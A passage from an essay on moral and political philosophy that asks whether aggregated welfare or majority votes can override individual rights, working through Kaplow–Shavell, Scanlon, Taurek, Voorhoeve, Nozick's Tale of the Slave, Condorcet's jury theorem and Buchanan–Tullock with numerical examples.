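| Outcome | Welfare per person | Total welfare | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 20 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Secret search | 20 | 100 | 5 | 95 |
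| Secret search and a small benefit for everyone | 20.5 | 102.5 | 5 | 97.5 |

The official prefers no search, although all five people would be better off with the search and the benefit. Reducing the penalty would not solve the problem, because even at 0.1 points, a benefit of 0.01 units each would produce the same conflict. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that nobody who accepts the Pareto principle can give independent weight to any principle of fairness, such as that punishment should fit the crime.

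Chang replies that a sensible theory of fairness would let people waive their rights to a fair outcome. He proposes ranking outcomes by fairness first, then moving an outcome above a fairer one whenever everyone prefers it. In the example, not searching still ranks above a secret search without the benefit, but a secret search with a benefit for everyone, however tiny, ranks first. This abrupt change makes the ranking discontinuous, so Kaplow and Shavell's proof does not apply to it.

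Chang sees no good reason to require continuity, which would exclude even some methods that consider only welfare. One such method ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person and breaks ties by the welfare of the next worst-off. Under this method, a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to people who remain better off.

Suppose a reform benefits everyone, but benefits one person by only a penny. If her outcome were two pennies worse, she would lose a penny, and considerations of fairness would suddenly apply. Kaplow and Shavell find it odd that such a small change could alter the basis of a decision. Chang answers that the two pennies matter because someone now has to make a sacrifice for other people's benefit. This is a good answer, because until she loses something, no one has a sacrifice to complain about.

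Like Gibbard's rule, Chang's method lets the ranking of two outcomes depend on whether a third is available. Kaplow and Shavell consider this dependence absurd, but Chang argues in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000) that we should expect it if people can waive rights.

The dispute later centered on what welfarism means. Two societies might each judge outcomes only by their members' welfare, but combine that welfare differently for reasons unrelated to welfare. In a reply, Kaplow and Shavell (2004) agree that ruling out this possibility requires further assumptions. They consider the possibility irrelevant, because people who care about fair punishment want fairness to affect decisions within their own society.

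That seems correct, but the argument does not apply to most disputes over rights. Kaplow and Shavell count a taste for fairness as part of a person's utility. If Dora would rather keep her privacy than receive the benefit, not everyone prefers the search, and the Pareto principle no longer requires it. The conflict arises only if she would accept the search in return for the benefit, and in that case the police could ask her. The proof does not show that other people's gains can outweigh the right of someone who objects.

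### The surgeon and the television audience

In *The Trolley Problem* (1985), Thomson gave the standard version of a case in which someone would certainly object. A surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon could kill him and use his organs to save all five. If each life is worth 1,000 units of welfare, killing him produces a net gain of 4,000. Nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not kill him.

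Utilitarians usually answer that the sum leaves out a further harm, since people would stop going to the doctor if they might be killed for their organs. Pomona College makes the same point about the sheriff who could execute an innocent man to prevent a riot, and adds that utilitarians who must choose between one innocent life and ten will decide by counting lives. Now suppose that nobody will find out about the transplants. The surgeon's act then produces the most welfare, but it seems no more acceptable.

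Most people count lives in other cases. If a lifeboat can reach either five swimmers or one, they think it should go to the five. Many also think a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people to a track with one. Their objection to the surgeon must therefore have something to do with killing a man to use his body, rather than with counting lives at all.

Another kind of case raises doubts about adding up welfare even when nobody kills anyone. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones is trapped after an accident in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him now by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, or they can wait an hour until the match ends.

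Suppose that Jones loses 100 units of welfare by waiting and that each viewer gains 0.001 units from an uninterrupted match. With fewer than 100,000 viewers, rescuing Jones immediately produces more total welfare. With five million, the viewers gain 5,000 units, fifty times what Jones loses. Giving extra weight to the worst off raises the number of viewers needed to outweigh his loss, but for any fixed weight, a large enough audience will still outweigh it. Excluding meddlesome preferences does not change the result, because the viewers' wish to see the match concerns only their own enjoyment.

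### Separate persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls made a point similar to Nozick's about the dentist. He argued that utilitarians treat society as if it were a single person, and so do not take seriously the distinction between persons. Jones, for example, gets nothing from the match that could make up for the shocks.

The diagnosis fits Harsanyi's theorem closely. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that the theorem links the right attitude toward inequality between people with the right attitude toward risk within one life. A utilitarian can deny that she has confused society with a person, because she has premises that lead to the same arithmetic for both.

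To see their appeal, suppose that five of six people will need organs, and each is equally likely to be the one who stays healthy. Each has a five-in-six chance of surviving if their hospital kills the healthy person to save the others, and a one-in-six chance if it does not. A policy of killing the healthy person is therefore better for everyone in advance, so Harsanyi's premise makes it better overall. John Harris described a similar arrangement in *The Survival Lottery* (1975) and argued that it is harder to reject than people expect.

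If all six had signed up in advance, the surgeon could at least claim that the healthy man had waived his right. But the healthy man came for a check-up and had signed nothing. He now knows which of the six he is, so it doesn't help him that the arrangement once improved his chances. The separateness of persons gives us good reason to consider how an arrangement affects each person in the end, as well as the chances it gave them at the start.

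Harsanyi also defended addition by asking what someone would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. On the street with twenty neighbours, she would have 20 chances in 21 of gaining 1 unit from white walls and one chance in 21 of losing 10, so white would be better by about half a unit on average. Rawls used a similar device, the veil of ignorance, but thought that people behind it should choose the option whose worst position is best. If everyone on the street starts out equally well off, that method favours pink. But Rawls meant it for choosing a society's basic principles, and applying it to every decision would let one person's small loss block any benefit to others.

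### Should the numbers count at all?

John Taurek took the separateness of persons further than Rawls or Nozick. In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), he considered a drug that could save either one person, who needs the whole supply, or five people, who need a fifth each. If he had no special tie to any of them, he would toss a coin, giving each of the six a 50 per cent chance of survival. On average, three people would die, instead of one if he saved the five.

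Taurek denied that five deaths are worse than one in any way that should matter to a neutral rescuer. He argued that each death is a terrible loss to the person who dies, but nobody suffers five of them, just as five people's headaches do not add up to one headache five times as bad. He also thought that if the one person owned the drug that could save either him or the five, he would be permitted to save himself with it, and asked why a stranger should then be obliged to save the five.

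Taurek's argument shows that nobody experiences the total of several people's losses, but a rescuer can still have a reason to save more people. Each of the five gives her a reason to help, and she can act on all five reasons without supposing that any one being suffers all five deaths. Taurek's conclusion is also very hard to accept with larger numbers, since he would still toss a coin to decide between saving one person and saving a million.

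Scanlon tried to keep the appeal of Taurek's view while allowing that numbers sometimes matter. He held that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it could be reasonably rejected by somebody. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so the viewers cannot combine their complaints. Jones's complaint about an hour of shocks is far stronger than any single viewer's complaint about missing part of a match, so the rescuers must free him however many people are watching.

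The strength of a complaint depends on more than how much someone minds. Scanlon argued in a 1975 article, which Chang quotes, that when we weigh conflicting interests we should ask why the benefits are desirable, not how strongly people feel about them. A viewer who would give up a finger to see the match has a weaker claim on the rescuers than someone who is about to lose a finger.

Scanlon used a tie-breaking argument to explain why a rescuer should save five people instead of one. If one person is on each side, their complaints are equal. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, she can object that her presence has made no difference, although her life is as valuable as anyone's. The rescuer should therefore let her presence break the tie.

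But the tie-breaking argument seems to support the surgeon as well. The healthy man and the patients each stand to lose their lives. If losses alone determine the strength of complaints, his complaint balances one patient's, and the other four patients' complaints break the tie. Scanlon can avoid this conclusion only by holding that a complaint about being killed for one's organs is stronger than a complaint about not receiving a transplant. That is plausible, but it relies on the right that the comparison of complaints was supposed to explain.

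Ordinary policies about risk are a further problem for comparing individual complaints. Suppose a higher speed limit saves each of a million drivers time worth 0.002 units of welfare, but also gives each an extra one-in-a-million chance of dying, an expected loss of 0.001 units. Every driver expects to gain, but one will probably die. If we compare her complaint with any other driver's after the accident, the higher limit looks indefensible. Many people would still accept it, and it is reasonable to judge such a policy by everyone's chances in advance, because every driver both benefits from the limit and runs the risk. This reasoning doesn't apply to Jones, who is already in pain while the viewers risk nothing.

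### Counting only comparable claims

Comparing complaints strictly one against another has the unwelcome result that a doctor must save one life rather than prevent any number of people from losing a leg. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve defend middle positions, under which claims may be added together only if they are serious enough compared with the claims against them. In *Morality, Mortality* (1993), Kamm considered a choice between saving one person's life and saving another's while also curing a third person's sore throat. She argued that the sore throat should not decide who lives.

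Voorhoeve's *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014) turns this into a general method. We first set aside every claim that is too weak compared with its strongest competitor, then add up the remaining claims and help the group with the largest total. Suppose, for illustration, that a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as its strongest competitor, and that a hospital can treat only one of three groups.

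| Group | Number of people | Strength of each claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will die | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will each lose a leg | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Will each break a wrist | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |

If we compare the groups two at a time, the leg patients' claims are strong enough to count against the dying patient's, and they win by 2,000 to 1,000. The wrist patients' claims count against the leg patients' and win by 3,000 to 2,000. But the wrist patients' claims are too weak to count against the dying patient's, so she wins. These results form a cycle, like the majority's preferences about the stairwell.

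Voorhoeve's method avoids an impasse by considering all the available groups together. While the hospital could save the dying patient, the wrist patients' claims do not count, and the hospital treats the leg patients. If another hospital takes the dying patient, the wrist patients' claims count again, so the doctors treat 300 wrists and let twenty people lose their legs. The doctors were not going to save the dying patient anyway, but her transfer changes which group they help.

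Voorhoeve accepts this dependence on the available options, arguing that a claim's relevance should depend on what it competes with. This defence was easier to make for Gibbard's rule, because what Prude would give up does depend on what Lewd might do. It is harder to explain to the leg patients, whose injuries and competitors for treatment are otherwise the same as before. A defender can still reply that the alternatives are also unattractive. Adding up all claims leaves Jones in the transmitter room, and adding up none lets any number of people lose their legs to save one life.

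Limited aggregation would not forbid the surgeon to kill the healthy man for his organs, since the patients' claims to life are as strong as his. It can rule out sacrificing someone to give many people trivial benefits, but a right against being killed for one's organs must also hold when the benefits to others are large.

### Rights that yield in a catastrophe

Threshold deontologists think such a right holds until the harm at stake becomes large enough, and the legal philosopher Michael Moore has defended a version of this position. On this view, saving five lives would not justify killing the healthy man, but saving a city might. Nozick left open whether rights have such exceptions.

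Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, attacked the position in *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000). Suppose an official may kill an innocent person only if doing so saves at least 1,000 lives. If 999 miners are about to drown, she must let them die. If one more miner comes down the shaft, she may kill the innocent person to save all 1,000. The last miner's life is worth no more than anyone else's, but his arrival determines whether she may save everyone in the mine. Someone could even make the rescue permissible by pushing an unwilling stranger down the shaft.

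One reply is that every method of weighing has a tipping point, and the last gram that tips a scale is no heavier than the others. Chang makes a similar point about his two pennies, noting that utilitarians can also change their ranking of two nearly equal options over pennies. On this reply, a right against being killed simply has a great deal of weight, and the last miner adds one life to the other side.

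The reply answers the complaint that the last miner counts for more than the rest, but it doesn't explain why the weight should be 1,000 lives and not 500. People accept vague boundaries elsewhere, though. Nobody can say exactly how many minutes late a guest must be to be rude, but arriving three hours late is rude. The official could also refuse to count the stranger in the shaft, along with anyone else put in danger in order to reach the threshold. Otherwise people could remove one person's right by endangering another person's life.

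If the threshold is measured in units of welfare, a large enough television audience could still justify a killing. If a life is worth 1,000 units and saving 1,000 lives meets the threshold, then so does any gain of a million units. A billion viewers who each gain 0.001 units gain a million in total, so the official would be permitted to kill someone to keep the match on air. The threshold therefore has to count only grave harms, which means combining it with some version of limited aggregation, the other middle position.

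Different rights can also have different thresholds. Saving one dying child is enough to justify breaking into the locked box for medicine. The threshold for the pink walls could be lower still. If pink paint somehow gave a neighbour seizures, the town could probably require another colour and pay for the repainting. But irritation differs in kind from a seizure, and it is hard to see how any amount of it would add up to an emergency.

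### Firm rights as the best policy

A utilitarian might accept nearly everything her critics say about particular cases and still defend welfare as the basis of rights. Mill did so in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He wrote that to have a right is to have something society ought to protect, and that it ought to do so because of general utility. He thought people need security more than almost anything else, because without it they can enjoy nothing beyond the moment. Pomona College contrasts this with Nozick, who based rights on features of the people who hold them. Mill would have had to give up liberty if it had turned out not to serve the general good.

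Harsanyi developed the idea in *Rule Utilitarianism, Rights, Obligations and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1980). He thought people should follow whichever moral code would produce the most welfare if everyone followed it, instead of calculating the welfare each act would produce. A code with firm rights lets people make plans and rely on one another. If surgeons killed one visitor a year to save five patients, they would save four lives on balance. But if the practice made people afraid to see a doctor and five a year died as a result, it would cause more deaths than it prevented.

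Chang recounts a related defence by the philosopher R. M. Hare, who held that ordinary moral principles are for practical use, often under stress. They have to be simple enough to teach, and in Hare's view they need not fit fantastic cases that nobody will meet. Hare admitted that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh their suffering, utilitarianism would favour satisfying it, but he thought it obvious that no actual Nazi had such a desire. Chang replies that the desire need not be extraordinary. Even if its intensity stays fixed, one can increase the number of Nazis, or reduce the number of Jews, until the sum favours persecution.

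These indirect defences explain a good deal about how rights work in practice. Officials often overestimate the benefits of what they want to do. If police may search any house when they judge that doing so would increase total welfare, they will soon judge that most searches would. It therefore makes sense to forbid such searches outright, even though some would have done more good than harm.

They are less successful when someone knows that an exception would be best and that nobody will find out. J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, thought that obeying a rule in such a case was mere "rule worship". Harsanyi could answer that a code permitting secret killings would frighten everyone once they learned of it. That is a good reason not to publish such a code, but a strange explanation of what the surgeon does wrong, because it concerns other patients' fears, and the man on the operating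 table has a more direct complaint.

The explanation also depends on who is afraid. A hospital that took organs only from members of a small, despised minority would not make most people feel less safe. In an example that Chang retells, Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that merely knowing such a minority was present upset them, and he worried that a utilitarian might favour removing the minority. Members of the majority could support a rule that protected only people like themselves. The minority would suffer terribly, but if it were small enough, its suffering might not outweigh the benefits to everyone else.

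The same is true of milder restrictions. When a town lets neighbours vote on house colours, householders who would have chosen white anyway lose nothing. They have little reason to fear the next vote, so the general value of security gives them little reason to protect the one person who wants pink.

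## Does winning a vote give a majority authority over a person's rights?

A council could tell the owner to paint her walls white because she lost a vote held on her street, without claiming that white walls would increase total welfare. Defenders of this argument have to explain why losing the vote gives her a duty to repaint that she did not have before. They have appealed to fairness, to the accuracy of large groups, and to what each voter would want for her own protection.

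### Fairness between voters

May's theorem gives the argument from fairness its most precise form. It shows that majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that meets four requirements. The owner's street has five voters, so under any rule that meets them, three votes must beat two. A rule that broke this pattern would let white win, or declare a tie, when three people voted for pink and two for white.

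1. The rule treats the colours alike, so reversing every vote must reverse the result. Pink must therefore win or tie when it has only two votes and white has three.
2. One of the three white voters now switches to pink. The rule has to respond to a switch, so pink must win outright.
3. Pink again has three votes and white has two. The rule treats voters alike, so it makes no difference which three people chose pink. But pink was supposed not to win with three votes.

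Any other rule must therefore favour some voter or some colour, ignore a changed vote that should decide the result, or fail to cover some pattern of votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that chooses neither option unless one gets a large enough supermajority. This rule treats both options alike, but one person's change of mind is not enough to break a tie.

This is a good reason to count votes equally once a group has a question to decide. But it does not show that the colour of one member's walls is the group's to decide, or explain why whoever loses the vote should obey.

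In *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011), the philosopher Thomas Christiano offers an explanation that starts from the fact that people who share a society disagree about what justice requires. Each has an interest in having the others respect her judgment, and no law can satisfy everyone. They can still visibly treat one another as equals by giving each person an equal say and abiding by the result. Christiano calls this requirement public equality. On his view, a citizen who disobeys a law merely because she disagrees with it puts her judgment above everyone else's.

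Christiano thinks an equal say is especially suitable where people have equal stakes. His clearest case is a "common world", in which nearly all of each person's fundamental interests are connected with nearly all of everyone else's. He thinks many modern states qualify, because so much in their citizens' lives depends on the same laws, courts and schools. A chess club is not a common world, so this argument would not support a club vote on what one member may eat at home.

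### Are majorities usually right?

Condorcet's 1785 essay, the source of the majority cycles, also contains an argument for trusting majorities. If a question has a correct answer, a large group can be far more reliable than any of its members.

Take 101 villagers who vote on whether a well is safe to drink from. Each is right 55 per cent of the time, and whether one of them is right has no bearing on whether another is. The majority is right whenever at least 51 of them are. The chance that exactly *k* villagers are right is

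C(101, *k*) × 0.55^*k* × 0.45^(101 − *k*),

where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 101. Adding this up for every *k* from 51 to 101 gives about 84 per cent. On average 55 or 56 villagers are right, and only about one time in six does bad luck bring the number down to 50 or fewer. Three such voters would be right only 57 per cent of the time, and 1,001 would be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

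By the same arithmetic, a majority is less reliable than a single voter when each voter is right slightly less than half the time. If each of the 101 villagers is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding more voters brings that figure closer to zero.

The theorem also requires voters to make their mistakes independently. Suppose that 41 of the 101 villagers repeat whatever the local newspaper prints, that the other 60 never read it, and that the newspaper is right 55 per cent of the time. When the newspaper is wrong, the majority can be right only if at least 51 of the other 60 villagers are right, which almost never happens. When it is right, only 10 of the 60 have to agree. The village is therefore right about 55 per cent of the time, no more often than the newspaper.

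A shared prejudice is worse, because it pushes voters towards the same mistake about the same victims. Majorities are therefore least trustworthy on the questions where minorities most need protection. Suppose one village question in five concerns a despised minority, and each voter is right 15 per cent of the time on those questions and 65 per cent of the time on the rest, which still averages 55 per cent. A majority vote among 101 such people would almost always be right on questions such as where to dig wells, but it would almost always be wrong about the minority. It would be right 80 per cent of the time overall, yet nearly all its errors would fall on one group, and a larger electorate would not correct them.

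Seeking accuracy can also conflict with the equality that Christiano values. If the villagers differ in reliability, and everyone knows by how much, they are more likely to decide correctly by weighting their votes. The formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes each weight proportional to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the voter's chance of being right. A chemist who is right about wells 90 per cent of the time should then have about eleven times the vote of a neighbour who is right 55 per cent of the time.

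In any case, a majority's accuracy does not justify overriding a right. Neighbours with good taste still have no authority to repaint the owner's walls. If they vote instead on whether she has a right to choose the colour, their vote can be accurate only if she already has or lacks that right. A reliable majority voting against her would then be good evidence that she never had the right, but its vote could not take the right away if she did have it.

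### Voting as self-protection

The third argument concerns which voting rule a person would choose if she wanted to get her own way as often as possible. *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (Rae 1969) considers a committee in which a proposal needs a minimum number of votes to pass. A member is disappointed if the committee rejects a proposal she supports or passes one she opposes. If she does not know what proposals will come up, she can assume that each member, herself included, is equally likely to vote for or against. For a committee of five, her chances are as follows.

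| Votes needed to pass a proposal | Chance that a given member gets her way |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 2 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 53% |

When three votes are required, the chance that at least two of the other four members agree with her is 11 out of 16. Requiring more votes makes it easier for her to block what she dislikes, but it also blocks too many of the proposals she wants. In *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, Taylor (1969) proved more generally that simple majority rule minimises the chance of disappointment, provided that members vote independently and future preferences are unknown.

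The Rae–Taylor theorem treats every disappointment as equally bad, because Rae thought it theoretically intractable to account for people caring more about some issues than others. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that, without this assumption, total utility is highest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to her stake, meaning the difference the decision makes to her. The owner would then have ten votes about her walls and each neighbour would have one. She would defeat four neighbours and lose to twenty, just as she did under the welfare sum. Voting weighted in this way is another method of adding up welfare, and it has the same problem with rights.

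The theorem also compares only voting rules and leaves out the option of not voting at all, which makes a large difference to someone seeking protection. Suppose the five residents can either vote on the colour of every house or each choose the colour of their own. A resident who cares equally about all five houses does better with voting. She can expect to get her way on 3.4 of them, compared with 3 if everyone chooses separately, since she is then certain of her own house and has an even chance of liking each of the others. But if she cares more than 2.4 times as much about her own house as about each neighbour's, she does better when everyone chooses separately. Most people surely care more about their own homes than that. The argument from self-protection therefore supports majority rule for the street lamp, but a private right to choose the colour of one's own house.

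Its other assumption, that nobody can predict how others will vote, fails for people in a permanent minority. Rae pointed out in a footnote that if three members of a committee of five agree to vote together for whatever most of them prefer, each gets her way 12 times in 16 instead of 11. The other two can no longer affect any result and get their way only half the time. If the three also share a religion that the two do not, the two may get their way even less often on religious questions.

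### The Tale of the Slave

Nozick thought that a vote could not make control over another person's life acceptable. In his 1974 book, he described how a democratic state might arise if people sold shares in themselves until everyone owned a share in everyone else. According to Essential Scholars (2023), the story shows that having a say does not help the losing side, since only the majority's decision counts. In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick (1974) then made the same point with nine cases, asking readers to imagine themselves as the slave.

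1. A brutal master does whatever he likes to you.
2. A kinder master beats you only for breaking his rules, and gives you some free time.
3. He has a group of slaves and distributes things among them fairly, considering their needs and merits.
4. He makes his slaves work for him only three days a week and leaves them the other four.
5. He lets them work for wages wherever they wish, as long as they send him three-sevenths of what they earn. He may change that share, recall them in an emergency, and forbid dangerous activities such as mountain climbing and smoking.
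6. He hands these powers to his 10,000 other slaves, who decide by vote what to take from everyone's earnings and what to forbid. You have no vote.
7. The 10,000 let you join their discussions and try to persuade them.
8. They let you mark a ballot, which they will open only if they divide 5,000 to 5,000. This has never happened.
9. They count your vote along with theirs. It decides the issue if they are exactly tied, and otherwise changes nothing.

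Nozick ended by asking which step made this no longer the story of a slave.

His last two cases give you the same influence, because in both your vote changes the result only in a tie. Even if the other 10,000 voted by tossing coins, a tie would occur less than once in a hundred votes. If they leaned even slightly to one side, a tie might not occur in your lifetime.

A democrat can answer that the move to case 9 matters because it puts everyone in the same position. In case 6, the others rule you and you have no share in ruling them, whereas in case 9 no individual has more power over you than you have over her. Your vote may rarely break a tie, but that cannot show you are still a slave, because by that measure each of the 10,000 is just as powerless and no one is the master. Nozick regards the 10,000 together as the master, but in case 9 you belong to the group that governs.

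This reply is right about standing, but it does not restore what the slave lost. The master's powers in case 5 survive every later step. The voters may still raise the share of your earnings that they take, call you back to the plantation and forbid you to climb mountains, although they must now impose similar measures on themselves. Ending the servitude would require taking some of these powers away from everyone, including the majority, and no step in the tale does that. The tale is therefore a strong objection to unlimited majority rule and a much weaker one to a democracy that cannot tell its citizens where to work or whom to worship. Nozick also meant it as an objection to ordinary taxation, but that requires his further view that people have as firm a right to all their earnings as they have to choose their work and religion.

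### Who pays for dinner?

The philosopher Michael Huemer reaches a similar conclusion with an example that doesn't involve slavery. You are at a restaurant with friends, and the group votes that you should pay for everybody. *The Uneasy Marriage of Liberty and Democracy* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2015) retells the example with a vote of six to one. Almost nobody thinks the vote gives you a duty to pay, or that your friends may force you to.

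Huemer's own essay in Cato Unbound (2013) makes a harsher argument. If five of your friends want to rob you and only three object, the robbery is still wrong, and he asks why a larger group calling itself a state should be different. In another example, a man collects money for poor children by locking up any neighbour who refuses to give. Most people condemn him, even if they approve of welfare programmes that a government funds in much the same way. Huemer claims that governments must meet the same moral standards as private people, whatever the voters have authorised. He grants that this does not immediately mean abolishing the state, but he also defends a society without one, in which people hire competing protection agencies and private arbitrators in place of the police and the courts.

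Some defenders of democracy emphasize discussion more than counting votes, and hold that a decision has authority if people reached it by exchanging reasons as equals. Huemer tests this view by returning to the restaurant example, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *We voted that you should pay, so pay up* recounts. He argues that even if your friends listen carefully to your objections and give their reasons before voting, you still have no duty to pay, because you had a right against coercion before the discussion began and a fair discussion does not remove it.

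Huemer also argues against Christiano that if equality requires people to advance everyone's interests equally, they would have to give away nearly everything they own. If it requires less than that, it does not explain why someone may refuse to give £50 to a charity that would use it well but may not refuse to pay £50 in taxes that the government would use less well. Christiano has a fairly good answer, because his argument for obedience concerns an equal say over shared laws, not how much good each pound does, and declining to support a charity does not threaten anyone's equal say.

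Another of Huemer's objections is harder to answer. Christiano's view implies that someone who disobeys a vote treats the others as inferiors. In the restaurant example, though, your friends seem to be the ones showing disrespect, because they threaten you. A principle against treating people as inferiors would condemn their threat more readily than your refusal.

### Which decisions need a vote?

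The friends at the restaurant can each pay for what they ordered, so they don't need to decide together who pays for everyone. But some choices in a state have a single outcome for everyone affected, such as whether a street has a lamp on its corner. If the residents refuse to vote, those who prefer things as they are get their way by default, and it is not clear why they should.

Suppose instead that the friends have shared every dish, nobody knows who ate what, and the waiter is waiting. Now a vote to split the bill equally seems to bind a member who suspects that she ate a little less than the rest. Huemer could say that she has to pay because she ate the food, not because of the vote. Eating the food explains why she owes something, but the amount was open until the group settled on a method. A vote to make her pay the whole bill would still not bind her. So a vote can create a duty when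 people need one answer and that answer treats them as equals, but the same group using the same procedure can also exceed its authority.

Huemer accepts that coercion may sometimes be necessary to prevent a disaster, such as the war of all against all that Hobbes feared. Huemer thinks this would justify only the minimum coercion needed, perhaps laws against violence and courts to settle disputes, but not farm subsidies or rockets to Mars. His standard seems too strict for the street lamp, since people who share a place have many things to settle that fall well short of a catastrophe. He is more convincing when he denies that citizens consent to every law simply by staying in the country. The claim that they do consent assumes that the state already has the right to set terms for living there, which is what the claim was supposed to prove.

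Christiano agrees that a majority can exceed its authority. He holds that public equality supports liberal rights as well as the vote, because people who disagree about how to live can treat one another as equals only if each has privacy and freedom of conscience, association and expression. In *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, a commentary on Christiano's book, Ten (2011) lists the freedom of private pursuits among these rights. A majority that knowingly violates the core of these rights undermines the equality that gave its votes authority.

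The philosopher Corey Brettschneider prefers to say that such a vote keeps some authority, which the injustice outweighs. Christiano replies with the case of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision carried real weight, that weight should sometimes justify a loss as small as hers. Yet a clear violation seems to justify striking the decision down, however small the loss. He compares the vote to a promise to do something seriously immoral. Keeping promises is normally valuable in itself, but keeping this one may have no value.

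In Hohfeld's terms, citizens have an immunity at the core of these rights, so the majority has no power there. This immunity fully protects the owner's choice of colour for her bedroom, and a vote about it would have no more authority than the vote to make you pay for dinner. The neighbours don't need a common decision about the colour, they have far less at stake than she does, and the room belongs to the private life that Christiano's liberal rights protect.

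The outside of her house is a less certain case. The neighbours may argue that the colour of her front wall is a common question because they want a uniformly white terrace, which nobody can create alone. Anyone could use this argument to turn a private matter into a public one. People who want a uniformly pious village, for example, could say the same about her prayers. To block the argument, a democrat needs an account of which matters are private that does not depend on what the neighbours want. The need for a common decision does not provide that account.

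Christiano's liberal rights do supply one for prayers, but probably not for paint. He thinks that public equality has to remain a minimal standard, since people could not all see it as equal treatment if it included every disputed claim. An ordinance on the fronts of houses that applies to everyone does not obviously violate it. So the democratic replies protect belief, speech, association and life at home against votes, and leave much of what people do with visible property for votes to regulate. Someone who wants the pink front wall to be immune as well will have to argue for a stronger right of property or for a wider private sphere. (People also disagree about where the core of a right ends, and whether a court should settle that or, as Waldron argues, a legislature is a separate matter.)

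### Is there a popular will?

In *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that the results of votes do not reveal a popular will, so a majority cannot appeal to the will of the people to override a right.

Part of his case was that equally reasonable voting rules can produce different results, for example when nine councillors choose what to build on an empty plot.

| Councillors | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
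|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | playground | library | car park |
| 3 | car park | library | playground |
| 2 | library | car park | playground |

The councillors' preferences stay the same, but the winner depends on the voting method. If each councillor votes for a favourite, the playground wins with four votes. If the two leading options go to a second round, the library's supporters switch to the car park, which wins five to four. If the council compares the options in pairs, the library wins, beating the playground five to four and the car park six to three.

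Riker combined this with majority cycles, in which whoever controls the order of votes can control the result. A skilful politician can also introduce a new option to split a winning coalition, and voters can hide their real preferences. Riker thought that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a result reflects what people wanted or how someone managed the agenda, because they see only the votes. He still valued elections, but only because they let citizens remove officials.

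In *Democracy Defended* (2003), the political scientist Gerry Mackie reexamined the historical episodes in which Riker and others claimed to have found cycles, including the American presidential election of 1860, and argued that the evidence supported almost none of these claims. He argued that people's political preferences are too similar for cycles to be common, and that reasonable voting rules mostly produce the same result when preferences look like those in real electorates.

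Mackie seems to have the better argument. The empty plot example shows that every voting rule can give a different winner from the same preferences, but not that this is typical. Even in that example, the library has a good claim to be what the council wants, since it beats each alternative head to head. The political scientist Nicholas Miller added in 1983 that cycles, when they occur, can help minorities, because a losing group can offer its support to part of the winning coalition and so doesn't have to lose permanently.

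The dispute between Riker and Mackie matters less for individual rights than their tone might suggest. Suppose 80 people out of 100 vote to close a minority's temple. With two options, no cycle and no manipulation of the agenda to explain the result, the majority does want the temple closed. Riker's argument therefore gives the worshippers no defence. Mackie's successful rebuttal does not help the majority either, because knowing what most people want does not establish that they may impose it on the worshippers. If Riker were right that votes express nothing, this would also weaken any bill of rights that owes its standing to a popular vote.

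### What it costs to be outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), Buchanan and the economist Gordon Tullock asked what voting rule a self-interested person would accept when her community was drawing up its constitution. They started from that person's choice rather than from a popular will. In the chapter that sets out their model, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (Econlib), she compares the costs of leaving an activity to private choice with the costs of deciding it collectively, which depend on how the community makes its decisions.

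Collective decisions have two kinds of cost. The first, external costs, are those that other people's decisions impose on a person against her will. Buchanan and Tullock, quoted in *Quotation of the Day 2211* (DBx, 2017), compare a factory whose smoke dirties a resident's laundry with a tax that she pays unwillingly for services in another area. They argue that the tax is just as much an external cost to her as the smoke. External costs fall as the required majority rises, because fewer measures can pass without her agreement.

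Decision costs are the time and effort of bargaining until enough people agree. Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, relates them to the share of the group that must agree. They rise steeply as that share approaches the whole group. If a measure needs everyone's vote, each person can refuse until the others pay for her vote, and the last one to agree can demand the most.

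The best rule is the one with the lowest total. These figures for a street of five are invented, but they follow the pattern Buchanan and Tullock describe.

| Votes required | External costs | Decision costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 1 | 61 |
| 2 | 36 | 3 | 39 |
| 3 | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 5 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Here a resident would choose to require four votes. If the subject were less dangerous to her and the external costs were a quarter as large, requiring two votes would be best, with a total cost of 12. If the external costs were five times their original size, unanimity would be best, because the total would be 58 with four votes but still 45 with five. A bare majority of three does not have the lowest total cost in any of these cases. Rae notes that Buchanan and Tullock saw no special reason to expect in advance that majority rule would minimise costs, although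 they thought it tended to do so under conditions like those of Rae's theorem. Rae also doubted that the two kinds of cost can be added on a single scale.

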